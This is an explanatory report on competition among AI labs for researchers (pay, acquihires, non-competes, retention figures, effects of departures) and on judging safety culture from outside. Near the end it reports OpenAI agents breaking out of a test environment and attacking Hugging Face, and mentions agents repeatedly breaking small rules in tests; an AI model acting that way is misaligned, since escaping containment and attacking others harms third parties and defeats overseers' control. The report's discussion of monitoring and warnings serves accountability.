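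Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff. He said it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. Raising pay only for people with outside offers also gives other employees a reason to seek them. But Anthropic's staff owned shares in a company whose value was rising fast, so refusing was less risky for him than it would have been for most employers.

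### Counter-offers and vesting at OpenAI

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that losing people to Meta felt like a burglary at home. He said that he and Altman were talking day and night with employees who had offers, and that OpenAI was adjusting its pay.

Much of that pay comes in shares that vest, meaning that employees gradually come to own them as they stay. Suppose a researcher is granted $8 million in shares over four years, and the share price triples in the first year. The three quarters she has yet to receive have risen in value from $6 million to $18 million, so a rival has to offer about $6 million a year in shares to replace what she would lose by leaving. If the share price halves instead, her remaining shares are worth only $3 million and she is much cheaper to hire. Shares therefore help a company keep people while it is doing well, but are much less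 effective when it is in trouble and most needs them to stay.

New employees often wait through an initial period, called a cliff, before any of their shares vest. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had told staff it was dropping its six-month cliff, which it had already cut from a year. This makes joining less risky, because a recruit who loses the job after five months keeps some shares. Recruits who quit early also keep some, so OpenAI was giving up some hold on new staff to attract them.

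### Acquihires

A lab that wants a whole team can make a deal with the team's employer. In an acquihire, the lab pays mainly for the staff, often without buying the company. It may pay a start-up for a licence to its technology and hire the founders and the researchers it wants. The start-up uses the fee to pay its investors and carries on with the remaining staff. A licence is usually quicker than a takeover, partly because competition authorities may not review it in advance.

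Character.AI is the best-known case. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company with Daniel de Freitas, another Google researcher. They returned in 2024, when Google licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). Love, Mascarenhas and Metz say in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* that the deal valued the company at $2.5 billion. The deal also covered technology and some of Shazeer's colleagues, so neither figure is the price of Shazeer alone. He left Google again less than two years after returning.

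| Company | Buyer and date | What the buyer paid | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Google, 2024 | Reported $2.7 billion, for a licence | Shazeer, de Freitas and part of their team |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion, for a 49% stake | Co-founder Alexandr Wang and some staff |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion, for a licence | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers |
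| Essential AI | Nvidia, June 2026 | Undisclosed | The team, including Ashish Vaswani |

Meta's $14.3 billion bought almost half of Scale AI, a working business that prepares training data for AI companies. The deal also gave Meta a head for its new lab, so only part of the money should be counted as a hiring cost. But some of the other labs that had been Scale's customers cut back once Meta owned so much of it. Scale laid off about 14% of its employees a month after the deal.

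OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf, which made an AI programming tool, for about $3 billion. The purchase fell through, and Google hired Windsurf's leaders and part of its research team. Most employees stayed behind without the founders, and a few days later Cognition, which also makes AI programming tools, bought the rest of the company. Staff with shares usually benefit along with the founders in an ordinary takeover, but in an acquihire, what they receive depends on how the founders and investors divide the money.

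Ashish Vaswani, like Shazeer, co-invented the transformer. Axios sees the Essential AI deal as the expected consolidation of start-ups and thinks it has little in common with one large lab hiring a researcher away from another.

### Compute, mission and reputation

Researchers also want enough computing power to test their ideas. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that recruits to other parts of Meta had usually asked how many people they would manage, whereas AI researchers wanted to manage as few people as possible and have as many chips as possible. He promised that his new lab would have the most compute per researcher in the industry. A small team makes this easier, because 100,000 research chips would give 100 researchers 1,000 each but 2,000 researchers only 50 each.

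Such promises are hard to enforce, because needs change and few managers will guarantee chips for years. Even Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, lost some of his compute at Google.

A lab's purpose can also attract researchers. Arthur Conmy, a senior research engineer who had worked on Gemini 2.5, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026 to work on AI safety, according to Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*. Axios reports that top researchers consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly, as well as money, compute and the lab's chances of leading the field.

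Outsiders can rarely separate these motives. Anthropic offered a safety mission, a popular product and unlisted shares all at once. Its flotation in November 2026 may help to tell the motives apart. New recruits now receive shares at a market price, and earlier employees will be able to sell theirs, usually after a waiting period. If Anthropic keeps its staff once many are rich enough to leave, that will strengthen the case that they stay for the mission and their colleagues.

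### Non-compete agreements in Britain and California

A non-compete agreement bars a former employee from joining a rival for a set time. British courts will enforce one if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. California law makes almost all of them void, and since 2024 this has applied wherever the employee signed. But the California law gives little protection to someone who lives in London, because their employer can go to a British court.

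Fortune (2025) reported that labs were using strict non-competes as well as very high pay to try to keep elite researchers. Business Insider reported the same year that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had to wait six months or a year, on full pay, before joining a competitor. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Outlook Business expected British restrictions to keep him from starting until 2027.

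If half of a researcher's knowledge of DeepMind's methods goes out of date every six months, a quarter of it is still current after a year's wait. A wait like this can hurt everybody. DeepMind pays a salary for no work, the researcher misses a year in a field that changes monthly, and society loses a year of research.

Employers can reply that non-competes make training worthwhile. A lab that teaches someone to run a flagship training run gets little back if she leaves the next month, and it may train fewer people if it expects this. But Silicon Valley became the centre of the industry without non-competes, so labs can't need them very much. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, credits the region's growth partly to laws that let employees leave for a competitor, as quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). The British government began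 asking for views in November 2025 on whether to limit or ban non-competes.

The labs can't legally agree to stop recruiting each other's staff, either. Apple, Google and several other companies made such agreements in the 2000s. The US Justice Department took action against them in 2010, and four of the companies later paid their employees $415 million to settle a lawsuit.

### Trade-secret suits

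An employer in California can still sue people who take confidential information with them. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, engineer Chang Liu and OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan. PPC Land reports that OpenAI has 400 former Apple staff. Lemley said that hiring hundreds of them is legal, but that OpenAI would have a problem if people took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

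Apple alleges a scheme to extract information about product design, manufacturing and suppliers. OpenAI denies it and argues that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft to discourage people from leaving. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to preserve copies of the data on 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The judge can enforce that promise, so Apple got most of what it wanted for now, though he hasn't decided whether anyone stole anything.

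OpenAI made a similar accusation in return. It said that someone who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and shown OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it has policies against using a former employer's confidential information.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that Apple's case isn't centrally about AI models. xAI's 2025 suit against OpenAI is a closer example. According to Particle.news' *xAI Sues OpenAI, Alleging Theft of Trade Secrets Through Targeted Hiring*, xAI alleged in its complaint that OpenAI had induced employees to break confidentiality to get source code and plans for launching data centres.

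Files leave traces that a court can examine, but it is much harder to prove that someone used a remembered fact, such as that a certain mixture of training data doesn't work. The law can protect knowledge of failures as a trade secret, but California courts won't keep people out of a new job merely because they will inevitably remember things from the old one. Trade-secret suits therefore protect labs' code and documents better than the experience that makes researchers expensive.

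### How many people stay, and where the others go

Many articles still cite the venture capital firm SignalFire's May 2025 figures on how many employees were still at a company two years after joining (SignalFire, 2025).

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta, whole company | 64% |

TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Anthropic's group was hired between 2021 and early 2023. These rates therefore predate Meta's campaign and Anthropic's growth into one of the largest labs. They come from self-reported LinkedIn profiles and cover employees in general, not only researchers. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture and the freedom it gives employees, but did not measure either.

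SignalFire also found that nearly 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. From OpenAI to Anthropic, the ratio was 8 to 1. Outlook Business and others misreported the first figure as DeepMind engineers being 11 times more likely to move, but the ratio also depends on the size of each company. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and the same share of each company's engineers switched, the ratio would be 5 to 1 even though engineers at both were equally likely to move. DeepMind was the larger company, and SignalFire accepts that this explains part of the flow.

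The newer figures on departures from DeepMind, which other outlets have repeated, come from an analysis that Zeki shared with Nolan (2026), who reported it in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The analysis covered researchers and engineers, but not managers, executives or non-technical staff. It used public information from August 2026, so it may have missed people who share little about their careers.

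DeepMind still hires more of these people than it loses, but its ratio of hires to departures has fallen from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

These ratios of hires to departures partly measure growth. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100, so that researchers are equally likely to leave either one. If the first lab doubles in size, it has to hire 1,100 people, a ratio of 11 to 1. If the second grows by 10%, it hires 200, a ratio of 2 to 1.

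Zeki also estimated growth, which allows a rough correction. Anthropic's technical staff has grown by about 152% a year. If it hires 22 people for each one who leaves, its net gain is 21, so yearly departures equal about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year (152 ÷ 21). The same calculation for OpenAI, with growth of 97%, gives about 21%. These figures are approximate because the growth rates and ratios may not cover exactly the same period. But SignalFire's older retention rates imply yearly losses of about 11% for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI, and since two different datasets show the same pattern, it is fairly likely that Anthropic keeps people better.

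Some of the evidence for a crisis at DeepMind is weaker than it looks. Zeki reports a net loss of specialists in language models and related systems, because they made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But at the most recent ratio, DeepMind gained about 200 joiners for every 100 leavers, which means it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff may have fallen while their number rose.

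Zeki also found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind since it appeared in 2021. At SignalFire's retention rate of 78% every two years, about 46% of any DeepMind group would leave over five years, or about 13 of 29. Established scientists may behave differently from new recruits, but the number alone doesn't show an exodus. It matters more who left and whether several went to the same rival.

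DeepMind's share of hiring for these roles fell most clearly in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most. DeepMind may not have hired fewer people, since competitors were expanding in the region, but researchers there now have many more places to work.

### The moves of 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and one of the field's best-known teachers, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In June, Shazeer moved to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic within days of each other. Jumper called DeepMind a "special place" and gave no clear reason for leaving, Hindustan Times reports.

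Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold and later on Gemini, also chose Anthropic. This fits the idea that one prominent departure encourages others, though all three could have decided separately in response to the same offers and frustrations. Demis Hassabis, then still running DeepMind, said that Google wins its "fair share of the top talent" and has the broadest group of researchers of any lab. Zeki's figures partly support him, since they show that DeepMind is still growing.

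Some researchers started their own companies instead of joining a rival lab. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years at the company. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le also left Google, and the four founded Discovery Loop.

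John Langford left Microsoft in November, after it moved his research group, AI Frontiers, into the division that builds its models. He wrote that the division's philosophy was "scaling, and aggressively not research", according to Mint's *Who is John Langford?*. Microsoft hasn't replied publicly, but the AI Frontiers web page describes the group as continuing frontier research inside Microsoft AI. Langford's complaint was about the work, so a larger salary would not have resolved it.

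### Who gains and who loses

Researchers with the rarest experience gain the most from the bidding, along with founders who sell their teams and the investors who back them. Anthropic has gained researchers from other labs on most available measures. Shareholders pay for the bidding, and colleagues who did similar work but attracted no offer may earn a fraction as much.

Smaller labs can lose the people they were built around, and they have to compete with professional recruiting teams. SignalFire (2026) found that human resources and recruiting make up 9.2% of staff at six leading labs, which would be 460 people in a company of 5,000. But the same market also creates small labs, because well-known researchers can raise more than $1 billion for a new company.

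People at the start of their careers have seen little of this money. SignalFire reports that new-graduate hiring has fallen by about 65% since 2019 at 12 large technology companies, and by about 76% at early-stage start-ups. Those figures cover technology jobs in general, but if companies all want experienced people and hire few beginners, experienced people will become scarcer. Each company still has a reason to leave the training to others, since a competitor may hire the people it trains.

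Universities were losing AI researchers to companies long before Meta's campaign. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left for companies between 2004 and 2018, and found that students at the universities they left later started fewer AI companies. A professor who moves to a lab may do better research there with more compute, but she no longer teaches the next generation of researchers.

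## Does research suffer when leaders and researchers move?

A researcher who changes labs takes her work and some of her old lab's knowledge to the new one. Suppose her work was worth 10 units a year to the old lab. It is worth 8 to the new lab, because she doesn't know the code there, but what she teaches her new colleagues adds 3. Research as a whole gains 1 unit, but the old lab loses 10 and its rival gains 11, so the gap between them shifts by 21. A departure can therefore do a company serious harm while making almost no difference to research as a whole.

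No AI lab publishes data from which anyone could estimate these amounts. The best evidence comes from other professions.

### Star analysts who changed banks

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. All had appeared in a magazine's annual ranking based on votes by professional investors. Analysts usually keep the same clients, city and industry when they change banks, so a fall in the ranking is probably related to the new employer. In the year after a move, 46% did poorly. Performance dropped by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

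Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found in *Can They Take It With Them?* that results varied widely around the average. Analysts who moved to weaker firms or moved alone declined most. Those who moved between similar firms did worse for two years. Analysts who joined a better firm or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

One objection is that people change jobs after their best years, so their performance would have declined anyway. That doesn't explain why the analysts who joined better firms did not decline, although those firms may have been good at spotting people who were improving.

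An AI researcher probably depends on her employer more than a bank analyst does, because she leaves behind the training code, the records of failed runs and the chips when she moves. If so, leaving a large lab for a start-up should hurt her work more than leaving a large bank for a small one hurt an analyst's. A move between two large labs should do less lasting harm, but even a two-year dip in performance is long in a field where labs release new models every few months.

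Hiring a star can also hurt the people already there. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria found that the star's new colleagues performed worse for several years, partly because managers gave the star more resources than equally good existing staff. Research by Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro, also on analysts and described in IESE Insight, suggests that lower-status colleagues lose resources and do worse.

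At an AI lab, the resource would be compute. If 500 researchers share 100,000 chips equally, each has 200. If the lab then promises ten recruits 2,000 chips each, everyone else has 160. If the recruits achieve less with their 20,000 chips than the other 500 would have achieved with 40 more each, the lab has lost research by hiring them.

### What colleagues lose

The harm a departure does to the people left behind is hard to measure, because scientists may leave a lab that is already in trouble. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They followed 5,267 pairs, each made up of one of these scientists and a co-author, and compared the co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had lived.

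After the star's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. The drop was larger for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's. It was no larger when the star had been well connected to the main public funder, so the co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than access to money.

These co-authors were academics with positions of their own, and the study deliberately left out trainees, so it measures influence between laboratories better than damage inside one. *Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) comes closer to the situation in an AI lab. It uses tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012, and a 2015 draft included 4,714 premature deaths. Eight years after an inventor died, co-inventors' citation-weighted patents were down 15% and their earnings were down 4%. Most of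 the effect came from close-knit teams whose members had learned to work together.

Neither percentage applies directly to an AI lab. Hundreds of people may share the code for a flagship model, so someone else can take over more easily than in a team of three inventors. But a researcher who leaves for a rival starts helping a competitor, and may persuade some of her old colleagues to follow her.

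Moving a whole team should preserve more of what its members have learned about working together. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy, but that team inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. This supports the logic of acquihires, though a team may still not suit its buyer. Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, in June 2026 and parted with them about four months later. Meta's spokesman told Gold (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Meta blamed different ways of working, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*.

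### How moves spread knowledge

Patenting fell in American states that made it harder for people to move by making non-compete agreements easier to enforce. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes that states made to their rules at different times between 1991 and 2014, mostly through court decisions. An average-sized increase in enforceability reduced a state's citation-weighted patents by 16 to 18%. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

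The study partly supports employers who defend non-competes, since companies spent more on intangible investment, which includes research. But they produced fewer patents, inventors changed jobs less often, and fewer new businesses formed. Patents that drew on other companies' knowledge fell twice as much as patents that did not, which is good evidence that people had been carrying ideas between firms.

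To test whether inventive work had simply moved to more permissive states, Johnson and colleagues compared technologies that were concentrated in different states. They estimated that if every state tightened its rules by the average amount, patenting in the average technology would fall by 23%, so relocation does not explain all of the losses.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, found a somewhat smaller fall of 13%. They saw it mainly at established firms, whereas Johnson and colleagues found an especially large fall at start-ups, so it isn't clear which kind of firm loses most. The effect may be greater in young fields, since ProMarket reports a drop of 32% in newer, faster-moving technologies and about 13% in older ones.

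The effect in AI probably runs in the same direction as in these studies, though its size may differ. Labs now publish less about their methods, so job moves matter more for spreading knowledge. But many of the labs are in California, where non-competes are already void, and the studies can't show whether more movement there would help. Patents are also a poor measure of training methods that companies prefer to keep secret.

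The knowledge also spreads unevenly. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Meta can teach her new colleagues how to avoid an expensive mistake in a flagship training run, but university researchers learn nothing from the move. Faster spread also hurts labs that want to develop AI cautiously, because a lab that slows down will lose its lead sooner. Researchers who move can bring safety methods with them too.

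### Meta before and after its hiring campaign

Meta began its hiring campaign after Llama 4 disappointed in the spring of 2025. It released no other leading model until 8 April 2026, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first from its Superintelligence Labs. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 on an index that combines many tests, placing it fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark did well on some health and image tests but was weaker at coding and agentic work.

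Three updates had followed by September. The testing company, Artificial Analysis, revised its index during that time, so only scores in the same column can be compared.

| Model and release | Score on the July and August scale | Score on the September scale |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 43 | Not given |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | 51 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August | 54 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September | Not yet released | 61, or 62 in a limited preview |

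Meta was catching up. Its model trailed the best model by 9 points in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and by 7 points a month later in *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). By September, the only models ahead of Meta's preview version were two Claude models, and its public version had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

The improvement is real, but it can't be credited to the famous recruits alone. Meta also redesigned the model's architecture, put its AI work under new management and concentrated its efforts on one main team. The recruits may have been responsible for the redesign, which would make it part of what Meta paid for, but existing staff under better management might have done some of it. Meta also started from an unusually poor position, and with so much compute it might have recovered from Llama 4 without hiring stars.

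Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scored 57 in August, three points above Meta's. Kahn and Goldman (2026) point out in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Chinese labs don't compete with American ones for the same researchers. Moonshot therefore reached that level without a hiring campaign like Meta's, though this doesn't show that Meta could have done so.

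At least one prominent recruit, Andrew Tulloch, didn't stay long. He joined Meta in late 2025 and was leaving by September 2026, after waiting for the company to launch its Muse assistant and models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* adds that his reasons are unknown. Short stays were also common among the star analysts. Within three years, about 36% had left the bank that hired them.

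### Thinking Machines and xAI

Tulloch had come to Meta from Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started with several colleagues. The lab raised about $2 billion in 2025. In January 2026, two more of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team.

The companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told staff that she had fired him for unethical conduct. OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Kahn and Goldman got no on-the-record response from Zoph or either company.

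Pay, limited access to chips and uncertainty about products could all have contributed to the departures. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money mattered most and suggested that OpenAI wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising, but this is one person's interpretation. The effect on the start-up's research is even harder to judge, because by then the start-up had released only one product, a tool for adapting existing models, and several papers.

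The three who returned to OpenAI moved together, to a company that had more resources and that they already knew. Those advantages protected analysts from a decline. But the three joined Simo's product organisation instead of the main research group, so their return may have helped OpenAI's products more than its science.

xAI lost far more of its founders, though reports of the number differ. Elon Musk started the company with 11 other people in 2023. All 11 had left by the end of March 2026, eight of them since January, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders*. The headline's "all 8" refers only to that year's departures, while the 12 co-founders in The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) include Musk, who stayed. One of the last to go, Manuel Kroiss, had led pre-training.

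Musk said xAI was "not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding. The company had merged with SpaceX in February, reorganised several times and cut teams. In August, just after SpaceX bought the AI coding-tool maker Cursor for $60 billion, he reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, relays this from a report based on five anonymous insiders.

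Yet that same month Artificial Analysis ranked Meta and Musk's xAI joint third among American labs, although Meta had spent the previous year hiring famous researchers and xAI had lost its entire founding team. In September xAI's Grok 4.6 was also level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Losing the founders evidently didn't stop xAI from producing a competitive model within five months. The company still had the founders' code and methods and a great deal of compute, and it had hired two senior leaders from Cursor before buying the firm.

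Even so, xAI might have done better if its founders had stayed. An overall score is also a poor measure of projects outside the main models. xAI cut its image and video team early in 2026, and SpaceX later laid off about 60 more people who had worked on it, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

### What happens to a programme when its leader leaves

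OpenAI had a different kind of turnover in 2026, mostly among people who ran products, infrastructure and operations. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on other outlets, counted at least 11 leaders who left and two who changed roles between April and mid-July, including some in safety. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites one count of 13 senior departures in 2026 by 21 August and another of seven departures or replacements since April. The totals depend on the period and on who counts as senior. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that every departure from the company gets extra scrutiny.

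A programme's leader is usually the person who argues for its budget and chips. When that leader leaves, the work may have nobody to defend it in the next review, even if it is just as good. Simo, for example, brought Zoph back and had him report to her. Six months later she stepped down for health reasons, and three other executives divided her duties. They didn't recruit Zoph and have their own priorities, though they may support his work just as strongly.

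Reorganisations can also merge a project into a larger group. Kevin Weil led OpenAI for Science, a team of about ten people. In April 2026 OpenAI moved the team into Codex, its coding-agent group, and Prism, a research application, stopped being a separate product. Weil left. The scientists could continue their work, but they now had to compete for attention in a group whose main purpose was coding.

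Promises, especially informal ones, are easily lost when leaders move. A vice-president may promise a small team chips for a large test if its first results are good. Unless somebody writes this down, the next vice-president may not know about the promise or feel obliged to keep it. Even a public promise needs someone inside the company to insist on it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for controlling advanced AI was meant to last four years, but both leaders of the team doing this work left in 2024, and John Schulman, who took over the work, left soon afterwards.

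In other cases, a leader leaves because priorities have changed. 智东西 argues that this happened at OpenAI, which had already cut back video, hardware and science projects to concentrate on business customers. Its data-centre chief, Chris Malone, left in August after 17 months. By then, OpenAI had moved him further down the hierarchy and was reportedly shifting from building data centres towards leasing them. Three people now share his work. His departure was probably more a result of the new plan than a cause of it, although neither he nor OpenAI gave a reason.

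OpenAI's models remained among the best throughout these changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July, one point behind the leading Claude model, and was two points behind a newer Claude model in August. These results are only partly reassuring, because researchers had done much of the work on those models before the departures, and most of the people who left didn't run model research. Any damage from losing infrastructure leaders would show up later, perhaps as a delayed data centre and fewer chips for experiments. Three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, went to Meta, so a competitor gained their experience.

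### When turnover helps

Some programmes should lose their sponsors, because a leader who has spent five years on an approach has a reputation to protect and may ask for one more large experiment when the evidence already favours stopping. Someone new can end the project without admitting a mistake, which frees its chips and staff for other ideas. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria found that some teams recovered only after the star they had hired left.

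Newcomers also bring methods that a lab lacks. xAI was behind in coding, so it sensibly hired people who had built a successful coding product. Recruits who haven't yet absorbed the lab's beliefs may also question them. In March's simulation, an organisation could no longer correct its mistakes once everyone agreed, and some turnover can prevent this.

But new leaders can make a lab's research less varied if they close every project that doesn't fit their plan. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, warned when he left OpenAI that a research lab can survive long term only if it keeps exploring different directions. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since OpenAI had decided to discontinue his project. He may still be right, and a new leader who closes a project rarely finds out what it would have led to.

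Labs can avoid some of the harm from these moves, whichever projects they keep. They can record failed experiments as carefully as successful ones, give each important project a second person who knows how it works, and put promises of compute in writing. Another easy precaution is to agree on a leaving date after the team finishes its current model, as Tulloch's decision to stay until the launch shows.

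## What is safety culture, and how can it be judged from outside?

A written promise of compute or careful testing helps only if someone can insist on it when a deadline is close. That depends on the lab's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people raise concerns about danger, listen to them and act on them. Outsiders can't observe these habits directly, but they can look at how a lab responds to warnings and treats the people who give them.

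### Where the idea comes from

In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine disabled several safety systems for a test, and a reactor exploded. Later that year, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term "safety culture" in their report on the accident. Their 1991 report, INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. It called for a questioning attitude among individual workers, but also set out duties for managers and governments.

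The advisers at first mostly blamed the operators, but in 1992 they gave more weight to the reactor's design, because Soviet specialists had known of dangerous flaws that nobody had properly explained to the operators. A better culture in the control room alone would not have fixed either problem.

The American space shuttle Challenger broke up three months before Chernobyl, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals since 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how, each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers widened the range of risk they considered acceptable, so slightly worse damage looked normal the next time. She called this the "normalization of deviance". On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters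 advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers.

Vaughan found that the people involved in the Challenger launch had mostly followed the rules. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats the disaster as a failure to combine knowledge that people in different teams already had. An AI lab could drift in the same way if its agents broke a small rule in test after test without doing harm, and staff gradually stopped treating this as a warning.

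Another sociologist, Ron Westrum, sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information.

| Situation | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone brings bad news | Managers punish them | Managers ignore them | Managers train people to do it |
| A danger crosses departments | People avoid responsibility | People keep to their own department | People share responsibility |
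| Something fails | Managers find a scapegoat | Managers apply the rules | People look for the cause |

A lab's type of safety culture can vary by subject. Its engineers may report software bugs freely but keep quiet about their concerns over a launch date that the chief executive has already announced.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They found that even a junior sailor on an American aircraft carrier could stop a landing. In one well-known case, a sailor on the Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

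Researchers picked these organisations for their good records, so the studies can't show how many others shared their habits but still had accidents. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, however good the culture is.

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, made a different objection in 2009, criticising the idea that managers can install a culture. People in an organisation have different interests and unequal power, and blaming "culture" for an accident can hide who set the deadline and who gained from it. If she is right, a training course or a staff survey will change little while the same people make the decisions. That is a reason to judge a lab more by its decisions than by the attitudes its employees report.

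### Signs that outsiders could check

| Question | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a training run or a launch? | A named person with a veto who isn't responsible for the launch date | The chief executive may be able to replace that person |
| How often do they stop one? | A record of every stop and every overruled objection | The lab may count ordinary delays as safety stops |
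| How does bad news travel? | The time between a warning and a decision by someone who can act | Staff may have given up sending warnings |
| Do safety staff have resources and rank? | Their compute, their numbers and whom their leader reports to | The lab chooses what counts as safety work |
| Do deadlines yield to findings? | Launch dates before and after a serious finding | An engineering problem may have caused the delay |
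| What happens to people who object? | Their pay, promotions and departures, compared with similar colleagues | Confidentiality can hide the reasons |

The number of launches a lab has stopped is hard to interpret. Suppose an honest review would find a good reason to stop one launch in ten. A lab with honest reviewers would still get through five launches without a stop 59% of the time, and through 20 launches 12% of the time. A lab whose reviewers never dared to object would never stop a launch. Twenty launches without a stop should therefore make an outsider suspicious, but five are very weak evidence, and labs don't release many flagship models in a year.

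The best-documented recent dispute about warnings and deadlines concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

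If this account is accurate, the executives put a deadline ahead of a finding. But the account became public through a newspaper and then a political letter, and a full record might show that the executives also ordered some improvements.

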